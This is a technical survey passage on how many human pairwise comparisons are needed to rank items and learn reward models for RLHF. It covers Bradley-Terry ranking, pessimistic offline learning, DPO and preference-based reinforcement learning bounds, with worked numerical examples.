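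Maximum likelihood works better than the spectral method in practice. *Partial Recovery for Top-k Ranking* (2020) shows that maximum likelihood also attains the smallest possible constant, while the spectral method does not. The earlier paper's experiment found almost no difference between them only because its rewards had a simple two-piece structure. With other rewards, maximum likelihood always did better in simulation, usually by a lot.

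Real comparison data rarely come from uniformly random pairs. *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs* (Yang and Ma, 2026) covers any connected graph. Both the MLE and Rank Centrality, the spectral method, find the top k once Nλ₂ exceeds a constant times e^(2R_max) · (log n)³/Δ_k², provided that Nλ₂ is also at least of the order of e^(2R_max) · log n. Adding comparisons never weakens the guarantee, even if an adversary picks the extra pairs after seeing the first results. This generality makes the bound looser. When all pairs are compared, it exceeds the best rate by a factor of (log n)², and for a chain it requires a number of votes that grows like n³, although the resistance calculation suggests n².

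Items can also be ranked without a model. Shah and Wainwright proved that ranking them by the number of comparisons won is optimal up to a constant, whatever the matrix of preference probabilities. The gap in their count is a difference in win rate (the chance of beating another item chosen at random) rather than in reward.

Recovering the full order depends on every gap between neighbouring items, and comparing items with very different rewards helps little. If the rewards on a long list are spaced about β apart, only about 1/β items are close enough to a given item for comparisons with it to be informative. *Optimal Full Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2021) therefore finds that, under Bradley-Terry, lengthening the list has very little effect on how accurately each item can be placed, if each pair is still compared at the same rate.

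### Choosing pairs as the answers come in

All the designs so far fix the pairs in advance. An adaptive learner can stop asking about items whose place is already clear. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) analyses a simple procedure of this kind. In each round it compares every undecided item with a random opponent and updates that item's win rate. An item counts as decided once the confidence interval for its win rate puts it clearly inside or outside the top k.

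With q_i for the win rate of the item in place i, this takes about

Σ 1/(q_i − q_{k+1})² over the top k, plus Σ 1/(q_k − q_i)² over the rest,

up to logarithms. The count for pairs fixed in advance is n log n/(q_k − q_{k+1})², which charges every item for the hardest decision on the list. Take 100 items with win rates spaced 0.005 apart, from about 75% down to 25%, and look for the top ten. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the adaptive count is 127,000 and the fixed one 4 million. If the top ten were all equally good and so were the other ninety, every decision would be equally hard and adaptivity would save next to nothing.

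The procedure uses no link function. Heckel and colleagues prove that a learner who knows that the data follow Bradley-Terry could not do much better, as long as the outcomes stay reasonably random. Such a learner still needs at least c · log(1/(2δ)) times the same sum, where δ is the tolerated chance of failure. The constant c is 0.164 if the worse item in any pair has at least a 3/8 chance of winning, and 0.07 if it has at least a 1/4 chance. Knowing the model therefore reduces the number of comparisons by at most a constant and a logarithmic factor.

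A minimum chance of 1/4 corresponds to a reward range of only 1.1. At a range of 6, the formula for c gives about one eight-millionth, so the theorem no longer rules out a large reduction in comparisons. In the extreme case where the better item always wins, a sorting algorithm finds the best item with about n log n comparisons, while the procedure without a model needs about n² log n.

Their simulations with ten items are consistent with this. Two algorithms designed for more structured data, one of them specifically for Bradley-Terry, needed fewer comparisons than the algorithm without a model only when some outcomes were almost certain. When Heckel and colleagues replaced some of the preference probabilities with random numbers, these two very often returned wrong answers, while the algorithm without a model kept working.

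The Bradley-Terry model is still useful when the pairs are fixed in advance. Raw win rates are comparable under the adaptive procedure because it gives every item random opponents, but they aren't comparable in a star or a chain. Suppose item A wins 40% of its comparisons with a strong item whose reward is 2, and item B wins 60% against a weak item whose reward is 0. Ranking by win rate puts B first, but Bradley-Terry puts A well ahead, with a reward of 2 + ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ 1.6 to B's 0.4. Because A and B were never compared, the votes can't determine which would win without an assumption that links the pairs.

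The result of Heckel and colleagues also covers only the order of the items, but choosing between policies that randomize over answers requires knowing the sizes of the reward gaps too.

### Why a list is not enough for language

A language model rarely writes the same long answer twice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 tokens. A new answer is a dot with no lines on the comparison graph, so votes on older answers do not constrain its reward at all.

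*Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) points out that ranking n unrelated items takes on the order of n log n comparisons even with perfect judges, because there are n! possible orders and each answer supplies only one bit. For 100 items, this means at least 525 comparisons. The paper's aim is to use far fewer when the items share some known structure.

Reward models for language have such a structure because they score all answers with the same weights, so they can score even an answer that nobody has compared. A linear reward on the small GPT-2 has 768 weights to estimate, no matter how many different answers the model writes.

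## A linear reward fitted to data already collected

When the reward is linear, the number of comparisons needed depends mainly on the number of weights, d, rather than the number of items. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse learning from a fixed dataset of n comparisons. In each comparison, a person chooses between two responses to the same prompt. They assume that these choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the reward is linear in d known features, with true weights η*. The maximum likelihood estimate of η* is η̂.

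The main theorems keep the features fixed, whereas in practice engineers usually train the whole reward model.

### The error bound and its proof

Write x_i for the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison i. The fitted gap for that pair is then off by x_i·(η̂ − η*). Zhu and colleagues bound the average of the squares of these errors, which we call E²:

E² = (1/n) Σ (x_i·(η̂ − η*))² = (η̂ − η*)ᵀ Σ_D (η̂ − η*).

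The matrix Σ_D is the average of x_i x_iᵀ over the dataset. (For a fixed list of items with no shared features, it is the Laplacian of the comparison graph.) If the data determine all the weights, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

E² ≤ C · (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n), with γ = 1/(2 + e^(−LB) + e^(LB)).

C is an unspecified constant, L is the greatest length of a feature vector, and B is the greatest length of the weight vector. If the data leave some combination of weights undetermined, the result still holds with a small extra term.

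The proof uses the average negative log-likelihood near the true weights. At the true weights, its gradient is (1/n) Σ (σ(g_i) − y_i) x_i, where g_i is the true gap and y_i is 1 or 0 according to the vote. Since y_i has mean σ(g_i), the gradient has mean zero, and any nonzero value is due to noise in the votes. The squared size of this noise is about 1/n in each of the d directions, so the total is of order d/n. The log(1/δ) term allows for samples with unusually large noise.

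The second step uses curvature. Between the true weights η* and the fitted weights η̂, curvature raises the negative log-likelihood by an amount proportional to the average of σ'(gap) · (x_i·(η̂ − η*))². If σ' is at least γ over all the gaps the problem allows, this rise is at least of order γE². The fitted weights minimise the negative log-likelihood, so the slope due to noise must lower it by at least as much as curvature raises it. That gives γE² ≤ √(d/n) · E up to constants, and dividing by γE and squaring gives the bound.

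As defined here, γ is the Fisher information of a single vote on a pair with a gap of LB.

### How large can a gap be?

The formula for γ should have 2LB instead of LB. A reward is a product of features and weights, so it lies between −LB and LB, and the rewards of two responses can differ by up to 2LB. Zhu and colleagues use LB in the statement of the lemma but 2LB in its proof and in a later theorem. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) builds on the lemma and also doubles the bound on a single reward. LB would be correct only if L limited the length of the difference between two responses' features, instead of the length of each response's features.

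The table avoids the ambiguity by listing the largest gap, R_max. It assumes d = 100 and a target of E = 0.1, and sets the unknown constants to 1. It leaves out the log(1/δ) term, which would add 3% at δ = 0.05.

| Largest gap R_max | 1/γ | Comparisons by the lemma, d/(γ²E²) | Comparisons by large-sample theory, d/(γE²) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.1 | 259,000 | 51,000 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 907,000 | 95,000 |
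| 4 | 57 | 32 million | 566,000 |
| 8 | 2,980 | 89 billion | 30 million |

For LB = 1, the lemma as stated gives the first row, and its proof supports the second. For LB = 4, one version gives 32 million comparisons and the other gives 89 billion.

In the last column, the expected value of E² is at most d/(γn), with equality when every compared pair has the largest gap. The lemma has an extra factor of 1/γ because its proof, like the proofs for a single pair, treats all votes as equally noisy. The last column is the better guide once the dataset is large enough to contain some dissenting votes.

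With the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B instead of 100, and a largest gap of 4, the large-sample figure is 23 million comparisons. It falls to about 930,000 if the accepted error is 0.5 instead of 0.1.

### A greedy policy that never improves

A small average error over the compared pairs can hide a large error on a pair that people rarely compared. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with one prompt and four responses in which this ruins the policy. The true weights are −1, 0.1 and 0.9. (The third weight affects none of the rewards and is there because the paper requires the weights to sum to zero.)

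| Response | Features | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

People compare response 1 with response 2 in n − 1 of the comparisons, and response 2 with response 3 only once. Responses 1 and 2 differ only in the second feature, so these comparisons determine the second weight more precisely as n grows. The first weight depends on the single vote between responses 2 and 3. Response 2's reward is one unit lower than response 3's, but the voter still prefers response 2 with probability σ(−1), or about 27%.

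If response 2 wins, the fitted first weight is almost always positive. Response 1 then scores higher than response 4, and response 2 higher than response 3, because each pair differs only in the first feature. The greedy policy, which picks the response with the highest fitted reward, therefore chooses 1 or 2 and loses at least 1 compared with response 4. Averaged over the possible votes, its suboptimality is at least 0.26 for every n. (The theorem states 0.1 for every n above 1, although its printed proof covers only n above 500.)

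E² still falls to zero as n grows, since the badly measured pair makes up only 1/n of the data. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, the error over compared pairs shrank, but the greedy policy did not become good.

The failure depends on the dataset growing in only one direction. If even 1% of the comparisons were between responses 2 and 3, the greedy policy would eventually choose response 4.

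### Pessimism and coverage

The remedy is to distrust high scores that rest on little data. A pessimistic learner considers all the weights that the error bound leaves plausible, and judges each policy by the lowest average reward that any of them gives it. It then picks the policy for which this lowest value is highest. For a linear reward, the pessimistic value of a policy is

(fitted average reward) − f · ‖Σ_D^(−1/2) (average features − v)‖,

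where f is the bound on E and v is a baseline feature vector. The learner needs a baseline because comparisons reveal only gaps. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the feature vector that is most common in the data.

In the example, response 3 can serve as the baseline. The gap between responses 4 and 3 equals the gap between 1 and 2, which people compared n − 1 times, so the deduction for response 4 shrinks like 1/√n. The deduction for responses 1 and 2 stays about the same size however large n is, and it outweighs any advantage that the one misleading vote can give them. With few data the learner picks response 3, which loses only 0.1 in reward, and it switches to response 4 once the votes show that response 4 is better.

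In general, with probability at least 1 − δ, the pessimistic policy satisfies

suboptimality ≤ C · Λ · √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)), with Λ = ‖Σ_D^(−1/2) (average features of the best policy − v)‖.

Λ measures how well the dataset covers the best policy. The learner chooses the policy with the highest pessimistic value, so that value is at least the best policy's pessimistic value, which is at most 2fΛ below the best policy's true value. The chosen policy's true value is at least its pessimistic value, so the chosen policy is at most 2fΛ worse than the best one. The dataset therefore has to cover only the best policy, and it doesn't matter how poorly it covers bad ones.

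Suppose the best policy differs from the baseline by one unit of a single feature. Suppose also that in a share q of the comparisons, the two items differ only in that feature, by one unit, and that in the rest they don't differ in it. Then Λ = 1/√q. If q is 1%, Λ is 10, and reaching a given suboptimality takes 100 times as many comparisons as when Λ is 1. For d = 100, a largest gap of 1 and a suboptimality of 0.1, the number of comparisons rises from 259,000 to 26 million.

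Λ can also introduce a second factor of d. If the feature differences have length 1 and are spread evenly over all d directions, each direction gets only 1/d of the information. If the best policy is one unit from the baseline, Λ is then √d, and the number of comparisons grows as d².

Zhu and colleagues also prove that for some set of features, no method can guarantee a suboptimality below a constant times Λ√(d/n). This applies when d is above 6, Λ is at least 2 and n is at least of order dΛ². The problem they use to prove this has d/3 prompts with three responses each. For each prompt, people rarely compare response 1 with the others, and response 1 may be slightly better or slightly worse than response 2. The learner has to determine which of the two is better separately for each prompt, using a small part of the data.

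The lower bound matches the upper one in d, n and Λ, but it does not contain γ. All the rewards in the hard problem are close together, so the lower bound does not show how large gaps affect the number of comparisons needed. With Λ = 2, d = 100, a suboptimality of 0.1 and constants set to 1, the lower bound is 40,000 comparisons, whereas the upper bound is 1.0 million for a largest gap of 1 and 128 million for a gap of 4.

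The pessimistic calculation relies on the reward being linear, and Zhu and colleagues note that it may be impossible to carry out directly for a neural network. A KL penalty is a practical form of caution. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that this penalty can make explicit pessimism unnecessary, because it keeps the policy's probabilities within a bounded ratio of the starting model's.

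### Rankings of several responses

Annotators can also rank K responses at once. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to this case by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator first picks the best of the K responses, choosing each with probability proportional to e^r, then picks the best of the rest in the same way, and so on.

There are two ways to fit a reward to rankings. One maximizes the Plackett-Luce likelihood of the full ranking. The other splits each ranking into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and treats them as separate comparisons, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. Zhu and colleagues prove that both estimates converge to the true weights and, when combined with pessimism, give a good policy if the data has adequate coverage.

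In large samples, using the full likelihood of each ranking of K items gives an estimate with smaller variance than splitting the ranking into pairs. It also had the smaller error in simulations with three features, by a wider margin for K = 9 than for K = 4. The paper's bounds appear to favour splitting, because the bound for the full likelihood has an extra factor of K⁴ and a smaller γ, but the paper attributes this to loose analysis.

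The pairs within a ranking are not independent. If someone places A above B and B above C, the pair A and C adds nothing. When all K responses are equally good, one ranking fitted with the full likelihood carries as much information as 2(K − 1 − 1/2 − … − 1/K) independent comparisons, each between two of the responses chosen at random. Splitting the ranking into pairs gives the equivalent of 3K(K − 1)/(2(K + 1)) such comparisons.

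| Responses ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Equivalent comparisons, full likelihood | Equivalent comparisons, split into pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 21 | 8.8 | 7.9 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 |

Splitting rankings into pairs therefore loses only about 6% of the information for four responses and 12% for nine. Counting the pairs as separate comparisons is much more misleading, because 36,000 pairs from rankings of nine hold about as much information as 12,000 independent comparisons.

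Whether rankings save effort depends on how long people take to produce them, which is not part of the theory. Zhu and colleagues assume that K is small, since people have trouble ordering many items at once, and cite a recommendation of at most seven items.

### Rewards that are not linear

For other kinds of reward function, the logarithm of the number of candidates can take the place of d. Suppose the learner has a list of N candidate reward functions, one of which is true. Maximum likelihood picks a wrong candidate only if it makes the observed votes at least as probable as the true one does. The chance of this is at most e^(−nh²), where h² is the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how much the two candidates' vote probabilities differ, averaged over the compared pairs. With N candidates, the chance that any candidate at distance h² or more wins is at most N·e^(−nh²), which is δ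 or less once

n ≥ log(N/δ)/h².

For small errors, h² is about σ'(gap)/8 times the squared error in the gap. With a largest gap of 1, an error of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a million candidates would take about 68,000 comparisons, and a billion would take about 97,000.

If the list is a grid of linear rewards with d weights that can each take m values, it has m^d candidates. The logarithm of that number is d log m, which is proportional to the dimension d. For an infinite class, theorists use a finite list that includes a close neighbour of every member of the class. Wu and colleagues prove a bound for a learner that has a finite list of preference models and collects comparisons as it goes, and this bound also depends on the logarithm of the list's size.

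Such a bound gives little guidance for large networks. If a network had a billion weights and each could take only two values, log N would already be 693 million. Any explanation of how such a network learns from fewer comparisons has to rely on something other than the number of weights.

Zhu and colleagues also extend their lemma to smooth nonlinear rewards, but part of the resulting bound does not shrink with n. It grows with the reward's curvature (how fast its gradient changes as the weights change). They leave open how to remove this part of the bound.

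Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, criticize this bound because it does not shrink to zero even with unlimited data. They also object to an earlier bound by Zhan and co-workers for general reward classes, which does shrink but depends on the complexity of the class and on a coverage coefficient that nobody can compute without knowing the true reward. Chen and colleagues prove a bound, stated in terms of the weights, that shrinks like √(d/n) and places no limit on the complexity of the class.

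Their result also has demanding conditions. Every possible change in the d weights must affect the fitted gap of at least one compared pair, to first order. Each comparison covers one direction, so this requires at least as many comparisons as weights. The weight vector must also be shorter than a threshold that shrinks like 1/d as the network grows, if the smoothness constants stay the same. The theorem therefore resolves a theoretical question about small models but has little bearing on a language model with billions of weights.

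They also say that the original bound for linear rewards does not go to zero as n grows, but this is true only if its extra term λ stays fixed. The bound does go to zero if λ shrinks like 1/n, or is set to zero when the data allow, as Zhu and colleagues recommend.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues illustrates the value of coverage. They fitted a reward function with 84 weights to preferences about a simulated running robot, using the simulator's own reward in place of human judges. After 100 comparisons, the fitted reward ordered 73.4% of pairs correctly. Collecting 50 more trajectories at random raised this to 77.4%, while choosing 50 to strengthen the least covered direction raised it to 96.4%.

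### When the best response leads by a clear margin

All the bounds so far shrink like 1/√n because they cover the worst-case margin for each n. The loss can shrink faster if the margin stays fixed as n grows. With n comparisons of a single pair and a majority vote, the expected loss is the reward gap g times the probability of picking the wrong response. For small gaps, Hoeffding's inequality limits this loss to about g·e^(−ng²/8).

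| Votes | Loss bound at a gap of 0.2 | Loss bound at the worst gap for that n |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.0014 | 0.038 |
| 2,000 | 0.00001 | 0.027 |

At a fixed gap of 0.2, doubling the votes cuts the bound by a factor of more than a hundred. The worst gap is about 2/√n, which is large enough for a wrong vote to matter but small enough for the vote to be wrong often. Doubling the votes reduces the bound at the worst gap by only 29%.

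*On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* (Chen and Tan, 2024) gives an algorithm for linear rewards whose expected suboptimality falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, n. If each prompt has one best response and each pair gets a fixed share of the comparisons, the expected suboptimality is e^(−Ω(n/H)). The difficulty measure H depends on how far each response falls short of the best one. Chen and Tan also prove a lower bound of e^(−O(n/H)), so the exponent is optimal up to a constant factor.

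To estimate the reward gap between two responses, the algorithm writes the difference between their features as a weighted sum of the feature differences of compared pairs. It limits each pair's vote share to the range that the bound on rewards allows, since a unanimous vote would otherwise imply an infinite gap. It then converts each vote share into an estimated gap and adds these gaps using the same weights. If several sets of weights are possible, it picks the one that gives the smallest estimated variance.

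The method needs data that connect all the responses to a prompt. If some feature difference is not a linear combination of the compared ones, Chen and Tan show that no algorithm can do well on both of two possible sets of rewards, even with unlimited data. Pessimistic methods avoid this problem by aiming only for what the data cover, but their guarantee is weaker when the data do not cover the best policy. The four-response example meets the method's data requirement for any given n, but the share of comparisons between responses 2 and 3 shrinks as n grows, so the exponential rate does not apply.

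For a chatbot, the exponential rate is most relevant to prompts with a clearly better answer. Many prompts have several answers of nearly equal quality, so the margins are tiny and H is very large. In a realistic dataset, n may never become large compared with H, in which case the 1/√n bounds are more informative. Choosing the worse of two nearly equal answers also loses little reward.

### Fitting a reward or optimizing the policy directly

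Comparisons can also train a policy without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and co-workers introduced in 2023, uses the fact that the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β determines the reward gaps. If π is that policy and μ the starting model, then

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/μ(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

That last term cancels in any comparison between two responses to the same prompt. DPO puts the formula into the Bradley-Terry likelihood and adjusts the policy to maximize the probability of the votes.

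Nika and colleagues compare DPO with fitting a reward first. The rewards are linear in d_R features, and the policies' log-probabilities are linear in d_P features, apart from normalization. They assume a solver finds the exact optimum in each case. In both methods, the KL penalty causes an extra loss that grows with β and with the distance between the best policy and the starting model. The table shows how the remaining error scales, omitting coverage factors and other constants.

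| | Reward first | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error at a fixed β | √(d_R/n) | d_P/(βn) |
| Choice of β for the smallest total loss | can be 0 | about √(d_P/n) |
| Error at that β | √(d_R/n) | √(d_P/n) |
| Added error if the true reward is not linear | a constant | a term that shrinks with β |

With the best choice of β, the number of comparisons needed depends on the number of reward features, d_R, for reward fitting and on the number of policy features, d_P, for DPO. If d_R is 100 and d_P is 10,000, DPO needs about 100 times as many comparisons for the same bound. The theorem for DPO also assumes that the policy features can express every reward in the linear class, so the policy can't have fewer independent features than the reward.

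At a fixed β, the error of DPO shrinks like 1/n, faster than the 1/√n of reward fitting, and Nika and colleagues infer that DPO does better when n is much larger than d. This advantage is on the objective that includes the KL penalty. It may not be real, because Wu and colleagues prove that a reward fitted by maximum likelihood also reaches an error of order 1/n on that objective if the data cover the best policy.

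DPO has a clearer advantage when the true reward is not linear. A linear reward model then has an error that more data cannot remove. DPO can reduce the corresponding error term by lowering β as n grows, if some policy in its class is close to the best one. Nika and colleagues report no experiments that test these predictions, and their analysis does not cover deep reward models or deep policies.

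They expect reward fitting to do better in tasks with many successive steps, because a simple reward, such as one for reaching a goal, can require a complicated policy. However, learning from comparisons of whole episodes can require more data. When Zhu and colleagues extend their bounds to episodes of H steps, the largest gap can be H times as large and γ correspondingly smaller. To turn the fitted reward into a policy, they assume that the learner knows how each action changes the state of the environment. Otherwise, the learner has to run episodes to find this out.

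## Reinforcement learning in an unknown environment: comparisons against episodes

A learner that doesn't know how its actions change the environment needs episodes as well as comparisons. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, by Wang, Liu and Jin, bounds the number of each. Its method runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which needs a numerical reward after every step, and gets those rewards from a program called the Preference-to-Reward interface. The program requests comparisons from people only when their earlier answers don't determine the reward.

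In the simplest version, each episode has H steps, and the reward for each step lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the state and action. People compare two state-action pairs. Both must come from episodes the learner has run, because people may find it hard to judge artificial states, such as images of random pixels.

### The Preference-to-Reward interface

The interface keeps a set of plausible reward functions, which at first contains every candidate. It also keeps one fixed reference pair, which the learner obtains by acting at random. When the algorithm requests the reward of a state-action pair, the interface goes through these steps:

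1. If it has already given a number for this pair, it returns the same number.
2. Otherwise it computes the reward gap between the pair and the reference under every plausible reward function. If all these gaps lie within 2ε₀ of each other, it returns one of them.
3. If they are further apart, people compare the pair with the reference m times. The interface converts the share of votes into a gap by inverting the link function, and returns that gap.
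4. After a vote, it drops every reward function whose squared errors, summed over all the gaps measured so far, exceed ε₀²/4.

The algorithm therefore trains on the difference in reward between each episode and the reference. This shifts the reward of every step by the same constant, which does not change how policies rank because all episodes have the same length.

Suppose the reward is linear in two features, and the reference has features (0, 0). The algorithm first reaches a pair with features (1, 0). The plausible functions give different reward gaps between this pair and the reference, so people vote. The pair gets 62% of the votes, a measured gap of about 0.5. A pair with features (0, 1) gets 43%, a gap of about −0.3. When the algorithm later reaches a pair with features (1, 1), the remaining functions all give a gap near 0.2, so the interface returns that number without a vote. Later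 pairs with those features don't need a vote either, whatever state they occur in.

### What the theorem guarantees

The number of comparisons depends on how complicated the reward functions are, how steep the link is, and how much error the algorithm tolerates.

The eluder dimension d_R measures the complexity of the reward functions. It is the length of the longest sequence of items in which each item could still be a surprise after all the earlier ones. Formally, for some ε' ≥ ε₀ and every item x_i in the sequence, there are two functions f and f' in the class with

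√( Σ_{j<i} (f(x_j) − f'(x_j))² ) ≤ ε' and |f(x_i) − f'(x_i)| ≥ ε'.

The two functions nearly agree on all the earlier items but differ on the new one. Up to a logarithmic factor, d_R is about SA for a table of SA unrelated rewards, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions, and about d for rewards linear in d features.

As before, α is the smallest slope of the link function over the gaps that can occur. The robustness g(ε) is the largest reward error at which the algorithm still finds a policy within ε of the best.

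Suppose the algorithm finds such a policy in C episodes when it sees the true rewards. Theorem 4 of the paper states that with the interface it needs the same C episodes, and that people answer

Õ( d_R² / (α² g(ε)²) )

comparisons. The tolerated chance of failure doubles from δ to 2δ.

One factor of d_R counts the different pairs on which people vote. People vote on a new pair only when two plausible functions disagree about it by at least 2ε₀, so at least one of them is wrong by ε₀ or more. That function still fits the earlier measurements, because the interface drops functions that don't. The definition of d_R limits how often this can happen.

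The other factor of d_R comes from the number of votes per pair. The test must never eliminate the true reward function, and it adds up the errors of up to d_R measured gaps. Each gap therefore has to be accurate to about ε₀/(4√d_R), which takes about d_R/(α²ε₀²) votes. Setting ε₀ = g(ε)/2 gives the theorem.

For tables of states and actions, g(ε) is ε/(4H). Wang, Liu and Jin also show how to make any algorithm robust to errors of 1/C, but with g(ε) = 1/C the bound on comparisons becomes d_R²C²/α², which grows with the square of the number of episodes. Their statement that human work does not scale with the algorithm's episodes is therefore informative only for algorithms that tolerate errors larger than 1/C.

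Votes reveal only differences in reward, so d_R has to be the dimension of the class after adding every possible constant to every reward function. This barely increases the dimension for linear rewards. But for a general class of dimension d, Wang, Liu and Jin can only show that the enlarged class has dimension at most of order H·d^1.5/ε₀, and squaring that bound adds a factor of 1/ε₀² to the number of comparisons.

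### Twenty states and four actions

In an environment with S = 20 states, A = 4 actions and H = 10 steps per episode, the existing tabular algorithm UCBVI-BF needs H³SA/ε² = 80,000/ε² episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. It explores by adding a bonus to the estimated value of actions it has rarely tried.

The number of comparisons is H²S²A²/(α²ε²). Single-step rewards differ by at most 1, so α is σ'(1) ≈ 0.197, and the bound is about 16.6 million/ε². The best policy can earn at most 10 per episode, so ε = 1 is a modest target. Reaching it takes 16.6 million comparisons for 80,000 episodes, or about 21 comparisons per step.

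Much of this total comes from the proof's generality. In a table, the reward of one pair can't be inferred from another's, so the set of plausible functions is no help. People could measure all 80 pairs against the reference, each to an accuracy of ε/10. That would take about 207,000/ε² comparisons by the same kind of calculation, or 41,000/ε² based on the Fisher information. This is similar to the number of episodes, but still a lot of human work for a very small environment.

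If the reward has dimension 5, for instance because it is linear in five known features, the bound falls to H²·5²/(α²ε²), or about 65,000/ε². The number of episodes stays at 80,000/ε². In general, the bound on comparisons is below the number of episodes if

d_R < α√(HSA).

The right-hand side is 5.6 in this example and would be 56 with 2,000 states. The guarantee therefore saves human labour only when the reward is much simpler than the environment. How much simpler it has to be also depends on the prices of comparisons and episodes. If episodes are simulated, human comparisons would still be the main expense even with equal numbers of each, but an episode on a physical robot can cost more than a comparison.

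In theory, rankings reduce the number of requests. Under the Plackett-Luce model, a person who ranks K items, half of them copies of the pair and half copies of the reference, gives K/2 independent comparisons. Wang, Liu and Jin doubt that anyone would rank identical copies independently and suggest that the saving may be an artefact of the model.

### Comparing whole episodes

People often find it easier to compare complete episodes, but the reward gap can then be as large as H, and the slope of the logistic link at that gap is tiny.

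| Steps per episode | Largest gap | Slope α | 1/α² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.197 | 26 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.0066 | 23,000 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.000045 | 485 million |
| 20 | 20 | 0.000000002 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |

For whole-episode comparisons, Wang, Liu and Jin combine the interface with an algorithm called OMLE, whose robustness is about ε/√d_R, so the bound becomes d_R³/(α²ε²). With ten steps and a reward of dimension 5, the bound is about 61 billion/ε², compared with 65,000/ε² for single-step comparisons.

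The collapse assumes that the noise in people's choices stays the same as episodes get longer. If people judged the average reward per step instead of the total, with the same noise, the slope with respect to the total would be σ'(1)/10 ≈ 0.02, and the bound would be about 320,000/ε². The theorem doesn't establish which assumption describes people better. As with single pairs, the bound depends on the squared slope partly because of the method of proof.

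Wang, Liu and Jin give a modified algorithm, P-OMLE, that improves the dependence on d_R. It keeps a joint set of reward functions and models of the environment that fit the data, and follows whichever policy looks best under the most favourable of them. In each round, people compare the resulting episode once with a fixed reference episode. The part of the bound due to the reward is

H² d_R ln|R| / (α²ε²),

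where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. The paper describes this as linear in d_R. For linear rewards, though, ln|R| also grows in proportion to the dimension, so the practical improvement is from a cube to a square. P-OMLE also gives up the separation between the two costs. It needs a comparison in every round, including rounds spent learning how the environment works, so a complicated environment raises the number of comparisons too.

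Comparing whole episodes also makes it harder for existing data to cover a good policy. Suppose an old policy picked one of four actions at random for ten steps. It chose the best action a quarter of the time at any one step, but at all ten steps in only about one in a million episodes. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024) show in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that coverage of whole episodes can be exponentially worse than coverage of steps, and that for unrestricted rewards the number of comparisons has to depend on the coverage of whole episodes. The problem is much milder if the reward has structure, as in the linear case.

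Zhan and colleagues also study comparisons between two actions in the same state. In their model, people judge an action by its advantage, the change in expected total reward if the learner takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards. The learner can often recover from a single bad action, so advantages can be much smaller than the total reward of an episode, and the slope of the link stays larger. The model requires people to foresee what optimal behaviour would achieve, which is demanding for a long task.

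### Asking at every step, or before or after exploring

The interface spreads its requests over the course of training. The simplest alternative is to ask people about every step the algorithm takes. This doesn't change the number of episodes, but the human work grows in proportion to that number, and training has to pause constantly.

The usual RLHF procedure fits the whole reward function before training the policy. This works if engineers already have a dataset that covers good behaviour. Otherwise, the learner first has to explore the environment widely enough to collect one, and Wang, Liu and Jin point out that this can be at least as hard as the reinforcement learning itself.

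*Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* presents REGIME, an algorithm that needs episodes for exploration but collects all human comparisons in one batch. It assumes a reward linear in d features at each step. REGIME first runs episodes to learn a model of the environment. Using that model, it repeatedly picks the two policies whose expected features differ most in directions that earlier picks covered poorly. It then runs each chosen pair once, and people compare the two episodes. Finally, it fits the reward by maximum likelihood and plans a policy in the learned model.

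The exploration doesn't depend on the reward, so people can reuse the same episodes for several tasks. For each new task, they only have to compare the stored episodes again.

The number of comparisons is at most of order

H⁵ B² R⁴ κ² d² / ε²,

where R and B limit the lengths of the feature and weight vectors, and κ is 1/α for whole episodes. It doesn't depend on how complicated the environment is. With ten steps, five features per step, B = R = 1 and total rewards of at most 1, it comes to about 260 million/ε², including the factor of 4 that the theorem states explicitly. The fifth power of H contributes 100,000 of this. (The paper prints κ as 2 + e^(2r_max) + e^(−2r_max), where r_max is the largest total reward. By its own definition the exponents should be r_max and −r_max, and with the printed formula the result would be 3.5 times as large.)

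A more complicated environment takes more episodes to explore. The learned model has to be accurate enough to predict the features of every policy, and in this example the theorem requires an error below about ε/4,200 at each step, ignoring a further logarithmic factor. If the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of episodes, as errors in estimated frequencies usually do, exploration takes on the order of 18 million/ε² episodes, times a factor that depends on the size of the environment.

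REGIME has to find the two policies that differ most in poorly covered directions, and Schlaginhaufen and colleagues note that this is intractable even when the states and actions can be listed in a table. In each round, their method instead draws a reward function at random from around the current estimate, trains a policy on it, and has people compare one episode from this policy with one from the previous policy.

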